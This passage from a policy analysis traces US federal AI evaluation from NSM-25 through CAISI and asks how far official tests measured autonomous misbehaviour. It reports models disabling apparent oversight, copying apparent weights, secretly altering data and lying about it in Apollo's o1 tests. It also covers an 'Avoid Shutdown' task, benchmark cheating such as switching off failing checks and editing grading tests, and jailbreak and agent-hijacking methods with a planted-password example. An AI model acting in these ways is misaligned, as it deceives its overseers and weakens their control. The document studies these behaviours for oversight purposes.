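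The gap in the last row has a reasonable explanation. A tester may need secret information about weapons to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, but not to check whether an agent can copy itself to another machine. However, the arrangement left autonomy to AISI alone, and no security agency had to develop expertise in it.

The memorandum's instructions on warning developers are also written for cases where a person uses the model to cause harm. AISI had to tell the developer if it or another agency found that a model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly". A separate duty to share feedback from the pre-release tests has no such wording, so AISI could have used it to report a model that misbehaved by itself.

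All the deadlines in the table fell after Trump took office in January 2025, although NSM-25 itself stayed in force until June 2026.

On 20 November 2024 AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force to coordinate this work. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to jointly develop new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names CBRN threats, cyberattacks, the protection of infrastructure and conventional military power as areas of focus, and leaves the list open with the words "and more". It does not mention autonomy, and it describes the aim as maintaining American leadership and preventing adversaries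 from misusing American technology. The task force continued after the Biden administration ended, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### Guidance without autonomy

AISI also had 180 days to issue guidance for developers, building on its earlier guidelines. Biden required the guidance to explain how to measure capabilities relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and automated cyberattacks. It also had to cover societal risks such as using models to harass or impersonate people, ways to prevent "malicious or improper use", tests of safeguards, and risk management in general. The required topics did not include how to measure autonomy, although AISI itself had to test for it.

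The two appendices in the January 2025 draft of NIST AI 800-1, on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, closely match the memorandum's measurement topics. The memorandum may therefore explain why AISI wrote no appendix on AI evading human control or on nuclear weapons, which Biden had left to the Energy Department.

Five days after Biden signed the memorandum, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, gave autonomy no more prominence when she presented the new work to an advisory committee. Her presentation, *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024), listed classified CBRN tests, planning for cyber, nuclear and radiological tests, and tests of two frontier models before release. Because a slide has to omit things, this is weak evidence about what AISI intended to test, but it suggests which parts of the job NIST, its parent agency, thought worth mentioning.

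### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

AISI could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed. On 29 August 2024, eight weeks before NSM-25, it announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set out how AISI would get access to the company's major new models before and after release. AISI and the companies would also study how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to suggest safety improvements together with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

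Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. NIST's announcement refers to "a range of risk areas" without naming any, so it leaves open whether the tests would cover autonomy. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency. The American and British institutes nevertheless published long technical reports on their first two joint tests.

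The first was on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. Biden signed NSM-25 two days later, and by then the institutes had already chosen their subjects and run their tests. The second was on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, and fell within the memorandum's 180 days.

That autumn, the two institutes and their Singaporean counterpart also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics problems, reading questions and questions in fourteen languages. NIST described the exercise as practice for joint testing. None of the three benchmarks measured autonomous behaviour.

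### How the joint tests worked

The institutes tested both models in three domains: biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude in a fourth, the strength of its safeguards. Neither test had a domain called autonomy, although UK AISI lists "autonomous capabilities" among the subjects of its own evaluations.

Of the areas tested, software and AI development came closest to autonomous behaviour. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said they tested this area partly because a general-purpose model might help somebody build a more dangerous specialised one. For example, a model that was poor at cyberattacks might still help develop one that was good at them. This corresponds to NSM-25's concern about automating the development of other dangerous models.

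Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The testing software gave the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or reached a limit.

In the cyber tests, the agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. AISI used 40 public challenges from professional-level competitions and gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately, and had experts grade them by the skill required. An "apprentice" challenge called for one to three years' professional experience.

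To test the agents on AI development, AISI gave them nine machine-learning problems, such as improving a program that identifies sea creatures in photographs. It put the results on a common scale with the formula (s − b)/(h − b), where s is the agent's result, b is a simple baseline, usually the program supplied at the start, and h is the best human result. If the supplied program identified 60% of the creatures correctly and the best human entry identified 90%, an agent that reached 75% would score 50%. AISI treated scores below 0% as 0% and scores above 100% as 100%.

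The UK institute used 14 groups of tasks covering software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, and adapted just over half of them from METR. The tasks took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours each.

### The scores

The table compares each model with the best other model in the same test. The cyber scores count a challenge as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The other scores are averages over single attempts.

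| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 40 public challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| AI development (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
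| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Two of these figures are uncertain because the reports are inconsistent. The summary of the Claude report gives 48% for the best other model in AI development, but its detailed results give 46%. For o1 at apprentice level, the summary by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, but the detailed results give 36%, as does NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

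Overall, o1 performed about as well as models already on the market, but it solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. No model solved any of AISI's cyber challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. All the models failed one of the UK institute's longer tasks, which was to write an efficient program for removing duplicates from a dataset and would take an expert about six hours.

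Small differences between models' scores are weak evidence of a difference in ability. Claude scored 57% in AI development in November but 49% in December, when it served as a comparison for o1, even though the agents could use more messages the second time. AISI had already found that Claude's November lead over its predecessor was not statistically significant. The early version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. It scored 24% on a set of tasks with faulty tools, compared with 72% for Claude, and the institutes warned that a better-adjusted version might do better.

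AISI tested the models on multiple-choice questions about practical biology research and compared their results with those of PhD-level experts. Claude did worse than the experts on most question sets, but slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could run its own programs. Similar tools also improved o1's results on sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biological findings for either model.

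These scores are now history: in December 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Malicious agents and a task called "Avoid Shutdown"

Two parts of the tests came closer to autonomous misbehaviour than the domains' names suggest. One was the UK institute's test of Claude's safeguards, which included harmful agent tasks, such as fraud and cybercrime, with simulated tools. Claude complied with 12.9% of the requests without any special prompting, and with 84.4% when the testers added a simple standard text designed to get around its safeguards.

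The result shows that Claude could be made to work through a series of harmful steps without further human help. This is one sense of "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", but a person had requested every job, so the test was about misuse. AISI's own tests were also about user requests, and they used public methods of getting around the safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that these methods worked in most cases.

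The other was a task, "Avoid Shutdown", which the UK institute included in the o1 test and classed as software engineering. The agent had to arrange for a program to write a particular value to a file after the agent itself had stopped running. An adversary might try to prevent this, for instance by ending any programs the agent had started. In one version, the agent could not see how the adversary worked.

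| Model | Single attempts that succeeded | Versions solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 21% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (earlier) | 19% | 68% |
| o1 | 11% | 57% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 21% |

An agent trying to escape its engineers' control would need this skill. The invented coding agent became similarly hard to stop because its copies kept running when the engineers shut one down. But the testers had told the models to make the program survive, so a high score is not evidence that a model would resist shutdown without being told to. The task measured a capability relevant to loss of control, and NIST's public summary does not mention it.

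### What the models did unasked

No published test in either exercise measured whether a model would misbehave without being asked. In every agent task, the testers recorded whether the model achieved a goal they had assigned, and in the safeguard tests they recorded whether it complied with harmful requests.

Some of the reviewers could have noticed unrequested behaviour. Experts from AISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of o1's attempts at the cyber challenges to judge how realistic the tasks were and how well the model might do at real ones. UK reviewers observed that Claude often tried a plausible solution immediately rather than experimenting first. Nobody had asked for this tendency, but it concerns how the model solves problems and has little to do with evading oversight.

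Private testers did measure unrequested misbehaviour in o1 before its release. The system card by OpenAI (2024) describes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. Apollo gave o1 a goal and a task to carry out on a computer. While working, o1 found clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It could then adopt their goal, openly pursue its own or pursue its own in secret. In some runs Apollo told the model to pursue its goal strongly, and in others it merely stated the goal:

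| Behaviour | Told to pursue the goal strongly | Merely given the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to disable what it took for its oversight | 5% | Under 1% |
| Tried to copy what it took for its weights | 2% | 0% |
| Secretly altered data to suit its goal | 19% | 6% |

The right-hand column most closely resembles the coding agent case, since Apollo neither asked for the behaviour nor pressed the model to put its goal first. When Apollo asked o1 about data the model had altered in those runs, it lied or denied the change 95% of the time.

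Apollo designed the situations so that scheming would be the best way to achieve the goal, and warned that they did not represent typical use, so these percentages do not show how often o1 would ordinarily behave this way. Apollo also had no access to o1's full reasoning. It thought such behaviour was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe because o1 did not seem capable enough as an agent, although Apollo had not tested this directly.

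OpenAI also had another model check the reasoning and answers of o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, on about 100,000 artificial ChatGPT prompts. The checker flagged 0.17% of the responses as deceptive. In about half of those, the model withheld information because of a policy it had imagined. In others, it made up references and appeared to know it. OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request. The prompts imitated ordinary chatbot requests rather than long agent tasks, so the results provide little evidence of what the model might do with control of a company's servers.

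Both methods were imperfect but available in late 2024, so a lack of methods cannot fully explain why the government reports contain nothing similar. The institutes had only a short period of access before each release, and they may have run tests they did not publish. NSM-25 would have made little difference, because it required AISI to assess models' capabilities.

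## What the January 2025 revocation ended and what survived it

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with the AI order listed 59th. Trump gave no reason that concerned AI. In the opening section he complained about diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism".

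Trump gave some reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that some existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Neither reason is about how Biden had defined the dangers of AI, and Trump did not argue that the definition of a dual-use foundation model was too broad or that its third example, on evading human control, was too speculative. The complaint about barriers could apply indirectly, because the definition helped determine what companies had to report, but Trump did not make that connection.

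In its December 2025 order on national AI policy, the White House described the revocation as ending an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and credited it to Order 14179. But Order 14148 had already revoked the earlier order, as the White House told the Speaker of the House in a March 2025 letter. "Paralyze" is also a strong word for an order that required large developers to report on their models but not to get approval before releasing them.

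### Reviews of the work already done

Agencies no longer have to follow an executive order once a president cancels it, but the work they finished under it stays in place until somebody changes it. Trump therefore ordered several reviews. In Order 14148, he told the heads of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils to examine everything done under the 78 cancelled documents. He also gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

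Order 14179 also required Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct the goal of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime if they could not do so immediately. The test was the same for every type of danger, so it applied equally to work on bioweapons and work on self-replication.

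Trump singled out only two documents, both budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave the office 60 days to revise them. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it on 23 July 2025.

### The fate of each instrument

| Instrument | After January 2025 | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a dual-use foundation model | Ended on 20 January 2025 | Order 14110 |
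| Duty to report, with the interim test list | Ended on 20 January 2025 | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act |
| Proposed reporting rule | Apparently never finished | The same act |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Still a draft in December 2026 | NIST's role as a source of voluntary guidance |
| NSM-25 | In force until 5 June 2026 | A separate presidential directive |
| Voluntary commitments | Never withdrawn | The companies' own promises |
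| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Not cancelled by either order | The companies' consent |
| Export rule on chips and model weights | Unenforced since May 2025 | Export-control law |

The reporting duty was the most significant immediate loss for oversight of autonomous misbehaviour, because the interim test list had been the only federal requirement for companies to report tests for self-replication. Losing the definition changed less in practice, because Order 14110 had not assigned any agency work on models that evade human control. Biden's instruction to AISI to test for autonomy was in a separate document, NSM-25, which stayed in force.

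Some of NIST's other work had a firmer legal basis than the order. A law that took effect in January 2021 required NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing. A president can ask NIST to revise the framework but cannot repeal that law.

The legal basis for Biden's proposed rules on cloud providers also outlasted the order. In the March letter, the White House confirmed that the 2015 national emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect. Trump had left in place the January 2021 order that first called for such rules.

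It is less clear whether the testing agreements survived. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service called them "previous agreements", which could mean that they had ended or only that they predated the June 2026 order it was discussing. Neither revocation order gave the companies or NIST a reason to end the agreements.

No later federal definition has adopted the three examples. According to the Congressional Research Service, the June 2026 order on frontier models uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models it covers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, quotes a broader description issued under that order, which refers to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That description is about general ability and does not name a danger. It could include a model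 that is good at deceiving its overseers, but only because such a model would probably be advanced in other ways too.

### The export rule on chips and model weights

Five days before Trump took office, the Commerce Department published a rule that carried part of Biden's approach into export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some "closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, noted that the rule used the amount of computing power used in training as a proxy for capability, as Order 14110 had. A model above the threshold would therefore need an export licence even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous.

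Biden's officials justified the rule mainly by the risk of misuse. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, warns that powerful AI "in the wrong hands" could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and aid human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The first two dangers match the order's first two examples, but the third is another form of misuse, where the order listed evasion of human control.

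Some of the rule's measures could still have restrained a misbehaving model. The rule capped the chips most countries could buy, and cloud providers could get a higher cap by meeting strict security standards. Such standards might hinder a self-copying model as well as a thief.

These measures never had much effect. Companies were due to meet the main requirements from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May Commerce told its enforcement officials not to apply them. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that Commerce promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it with a simpler one. Commerce sent a draft replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March without explanation. A former official told Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. Commerce had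 called Biden's version "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people familiar with the new draft thought it also seemed quite burdensome.

Commentators disagree about whether the control on model weights still exists. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats the rule as rescinded in May 2025, while Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes the entry for weights as "currently not enforced". If the formal rescission is still only planned, as BTW Media reports, the second description is more accurate, and Commerce could in principle start enforcing the control again without writing a new rule.

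The question mattered in practice in June 2026, when Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. The Harvard essay argues that Commerce was unlikely to have been able to rely on the entry for weights, on the view that the rule was gone.

### From AISI to CAISI

The change in NIST's mandate began with its terminology. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the AI Safety Institute's outside research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety" and asked them to prioritise reducing ideological bias, one of the concerns in Order 14179. Dropping the term did not target autonomous misbehaviour in particular, because "AI safety" commonly covers misuse and accidents as well.

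On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He could do this without Congress because no law had created the institute. The House Science Committee had approved a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar centre, but the bill had apparently not become law by January 2026, when the committee was still describing what it would do. NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would remain part of the agency.

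Lutnick kept much of the job that Biden had given AISI in NSM-25. The renamed centre, CAISI, would still be industry's main government contact for testing and still run unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements. But the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name, and it directs CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". NSM-25 had listed the same three subjects in the same order, followed by "system autonomy".

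| Subject of testing | NSM-25, October 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Named | Named |
| System autonomy | Named | Not named |
| Models that automate the development of other dangerous models | Named | Not named |
| Human and civil rights | Where appropriate | Not named |
| Backdoors and covert behaviour in adversaries' AI | Not named | Named |
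| Other risks | Where appropriate | Left open by "such as" |

The item on backdoors comes closest to autonomous misbehaviour. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a system, such as a coding assistant that inserts security flaws only when it recognises a certain customer. The user didn't ask for this behaviour, but whoever planted it wanted it, so it is a form of misuse. A test for covert behaviour might also find deception that nobody planted. However, Lutnick assigned this work only for adversaries' systems, so it would not cover the hypothetical coding agent if an American company had developed its underlying model.

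Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". If it means that someone has already shown the ability in tests, it is a poor reason for dropping autonomy. Apollo Research had reported six months earlier that o1 sometimes tried to disable what appeared to be its oversight, and the UK institute had published its first results on the stages of self-replication in April. If it means harm that has already occurred outside a laboratory, the case for listing autonomy was weaker in June 2025, but listing AI-assisted chemical weapons would also have been hard to justify. The list was open-ended, so CAISI could have added autonomy as the evidence grew.

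### The case for the change and the replies

Lutnick argued that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would help American companies compete, assess foreign systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) said the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

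There is a reasonable case for a small testing body to concentrate on measurable dangers to national security. Lutnick's complaint about regulation is less convincing, since the institute could not regulate anyone and companies had let it test their models voluntarily. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, found the statement "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to keep those standards from limiting innovators.

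A month later, in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) called the new name a sign of a deeper shift from reducing long-term risks to pursuing speed and global competition. By contrast, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

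For misuse, the evidence favours continuity, because all three named subjects came from Biden's list. Carvao's reading fits autonomy better, although the revocation's immediate effect was mostly to remove an instruction. AISI's two published pre-release tests had not measured whether models misbehaved without being asked, so CAISI had no visible programme of such tests to close.

The Congressional Research Service described the wider change as an apparent shift from AI safety, for example "encoding alignment with human values", to protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. This somewhat overstates Order 14110's focus on alignment, since most of its security work was already about weapons and cyberattacks.

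### The end of NSM-25

NSM-25 had been vulnerable from the start of Trump's term. Biden wrote it to carry out an instruction in Order 14110, so it fell within the reviews of work done under that order, as well as the separate review of national security memoranda. It nevertheless stayed in force until June 2026. Because a cabinet secretary cannot repeal a presidential memorandum, CAISI had two lists of subjects for a year after Lutnick's announcement, his and the one in NSM-25, which still included system autonomy. NSM-25 also required the institute to send the president a summary of its test findings by 21 July 2025 and every year after that. But a centre that reports to the Commerce Secretary had little reason to prioritise Biden's list.

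Trump removed the conflict on 5 June 2026 by replacing NSM-25 with NSPM-11. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House said the old memorandum had burdened the government with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. It did not complain about testing for autonomy. EPIC, a privacy group, responded in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text paid "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties while telling agencies little about how to protect them.

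NSPM-11 does not require commercial models to be tested for autonomous behaviour before release, but it does require the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which an agent that deleted its own logs would undermine. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to the opposite of misalignment. The memorandum is more specific about a different loss of control, in which a supplier or adversary switches off or alters a system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can do this without the government's knowledge and approval.

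## Security evaluations under the July 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's testing centre CAISI, the Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan is mostly about helping American companies build AI faster and sell it abroad, with less than a page on the dangers CAISI should look for. It makes recommendations to federal agencies but sets no deadlines for them.

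### The risks and the testers

In the plan, the White House warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks and the development of CBRNE weapons (CBRN weapons plus explosives), as well as "novel security vulnerabilities". Cyberattacks and CBRN weapons were also the first two examples of risk in Executive Order 14110. The plan's list does not include the order's third example, evasion of human control.

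The plan does not define the new vulnerabilities. Elsewhere, it uses the word for weaknesses that an attacker exploits, for example by corrupting a model's training data. If the word has the same meaning here, all the named risks involve a hostile person.

The plan's introduction is broader. In it, Trump's advisers wrote that the country must stop malicious people from misusing or stealing its technology, and must also "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The hypothetical coding agent that copied itself and deleted the logs could count as an unforeseen risk, but none of the plan's recommendations assigns that kind of monitoring to an agency.

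The plan divides the testing by the developer's nationality. CAISI would work with American developers, and with agencies with expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks, to test American frontier models for national security risks. CAISI and the national security agencies would examine adversaries' models for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". As in Lutnick's June statement, the testing programme treats a model's own bad behaviour mainly as something a foreign developer might have planted.

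The White House also argued for testing American models on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so the risks in its models are likely to be a preview of what adversaries will soon have. This argument makes more sense for capabilities than for propensities. A rival that catches up will be able to do much the same things, but whether a model tends to deceive its overseers depends on how its developer trained it. A foreign model with equal abilities might not share that tendency.

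The plan's biosecurity section also concerns misuse. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to buy genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Biden had asked for a similar funding condition, but the plan calls for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation and a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

### Alignment, deception and autonomy in the rest of the plan

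Some of the vocabulary of autonomous misbehaviour does appear in the plan, mostly with other meanings:

| Term | Use in the Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Alignment | How closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points; allies' agreement on export controls |
| Autonomous | Drones; a military proving ground for AI and "autonomous systems" |
| Control | Mostly export controls; also research on "AI control systems" |
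| Deception | None; the nearest subject is fake evidence that people make with AI |
| Loss of control | None |
| Self-replication | None |

The research on control systems is part of a wider programme on understanding and predicting AI, but the plan does not connect it to frontier model testing.

Another passage deals with AI systems that fail by accident, without anyone having attacked them. The White House recommended that NIST work with industry to include AI in the standards and methods of incident response teams, to minimise the damage a failure does to critical services. This incident work later produced the clearest federal description of autonomous misbehaviour.

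Like Lutnick's list, the plan's list of risks is open-ended, so CAISI could still have tested American models for deception or autonomy.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first major evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* are a mixture of capability and conduct:

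| Finding | What it measures | Who wants the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Capability | The tester |
| DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models | Conduct | The user |
| Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as those based on American frontier models | Conduct | An outside attacker |
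| DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | Conduct | Possibly the developer or its government |

A jailbreak is a request phrased to get around a model's safeguards. Of the three DeepSeek models evaluated, R1-0528 was the most secure against both jailbreaks and planted instructions.

Agent hijacking is when an AI agent follows instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI explained that the attacker puts them in something the agent will read during its work, such as an email, a website or a code repository. For example, a coding agent might open a bug report containing an instruction to send the company's passwords to a stranger. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents running on DeepSeek's models sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

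The centre had tested agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way before, using AgentDojo, a public set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich. According to CAISI, AgentDojo simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack, and gives the agent tools to use in each.

The twelvefold difference is hard to interpret because NIST's summary does not give the underlying rates. DeepSeek's agents could have followed 60% of the planted instructions and the American agents 5%, or the rates could have been 6% and 0.5%. A 60% rate would make DeepSeek's agents unusable for sensitive work, while 6% might be tolerable for some jobs.

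Hijacking tests come closer to measuring autonomous misbehaviour than capability tests do, because they record harmful actions that the agent's user did not request. But an attacker requests those actions, so an agent could pass the tests by ignoring every planted instruction and still delete its own logs to avoid a shutdown.

The Action Plan had asked CAISI to consider backdoors, but none of the key findings concerns them. A backdoor is difficult to find because a tester would have to guess what triggers it. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The results support a warning that outsiders could easily manipulate these DeepSeek models, but they do not show that DeepSeek had sabotaged the models.

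### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI later tested more Chinese models, mainly for capability. It judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 and found it highly censored in Chinese. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI estimated that the best American models were about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

To make such estimates, the centre combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a version of the standard model of test-taking. A lead of d points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400). If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. The scale does not measure how a model behaves when nobody is directing it.

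CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers conduct. The centre built a private hijacking test, HijackEval, in which agents handle made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. It combined four malicious tasks with these three places to hide instructions, and used 31 publicly known attacks. For each model and combination, it chose the attack that worked best on one set of examples and measured that attack's success rate on another. This imitates a real attacker, who would practise first, and avoids counting attacks that worked only by luck.

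No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing and refining attacks for each model, though it tried only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but not for as long as the closed American models. The weakness CAISI found in DeepSeek's models is therefore not common to all Chinese models.

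GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether a request looked malicious. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the refusals away, so CAISI treated its results as showing how easy misuse would be by prompting alone.

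For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of leading American models with some safeguards switched off, because refusals would have lowered their scores. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The assessment covers capabilities, safeguards and hijacking, but lists no test for backdoors.

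A joint British and American test later that July covered only cyberattacks. The main exercise in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

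The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, poorly defended company systems "when directed to do so and given initial network access". "Autonomously" means only that the model had no help during the attack, and the exercise measures capability. The attack was easier than a real one because the network had no defenders and had been built with a route through it.

### Models that cheat in tests

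CAISI came closest to measuring autonomous misbehaviour while trying to solve a different problem. In late 2025 it used a language model to search old records of its agent tests for cheating, and people checked each successful case that the tool found. CAISI distinguished between agents that found information they should not have had and agents that satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task:

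| Test | What the agents did | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 software bugs | Looked up a later version of the code, with the bug fixed | o3 on two tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the grader's checks without a genuine fix | o4-mini on five tasks |
| CVE-Bench, 15 software vulnerabilities | Achieved the required effect without using the intended flaw | Several models, including Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o |

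In the CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o had to send a web server a request designed to trap it in an endless loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. In one of the bug-fixing tasks, o4-mini simply switched off a check in the program that was failing.

Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks, with o4-mini's five cases amounting to 1% of its tasks. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some guessed in most of their attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, several models edited the tests used to grade their work, but the grading system restored the originals. CAISI warned that its tool might have missed cases and that it had tested some models more often than others, so the counts are not a reliable ranking.

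Nobody had told the agents to cheat, so these records are evidence of propensity, though not all of them show misbehaviour. An agent that looks up a solution online may be doing what a sensible programmer would do, if nobody has forbidden it. Switching off a failing check is more worrying, because a customer might believe the program was fixed. The coding agent in the invented case also did what its task seemed to reward, in a way its engineers would have rejected.

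CAISI treated cheating as a threat to the accuracy of its scores and planned to make its tests harder to cheat on. This is sensible for a testing body, but closing loopholes also removes chances to see which models would exploit them. Nearly all the successful cases of cheating in these records involved American models, and the plan's search for malicious behaviour would have missed them because it covers only adversaries' systems.

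### CAISI's agreements and current mandate

Anthropic and OpenAI had already opened their models to the government. In May 2026 several other companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give it access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. NIST reports that the centre has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that agencies might buy.

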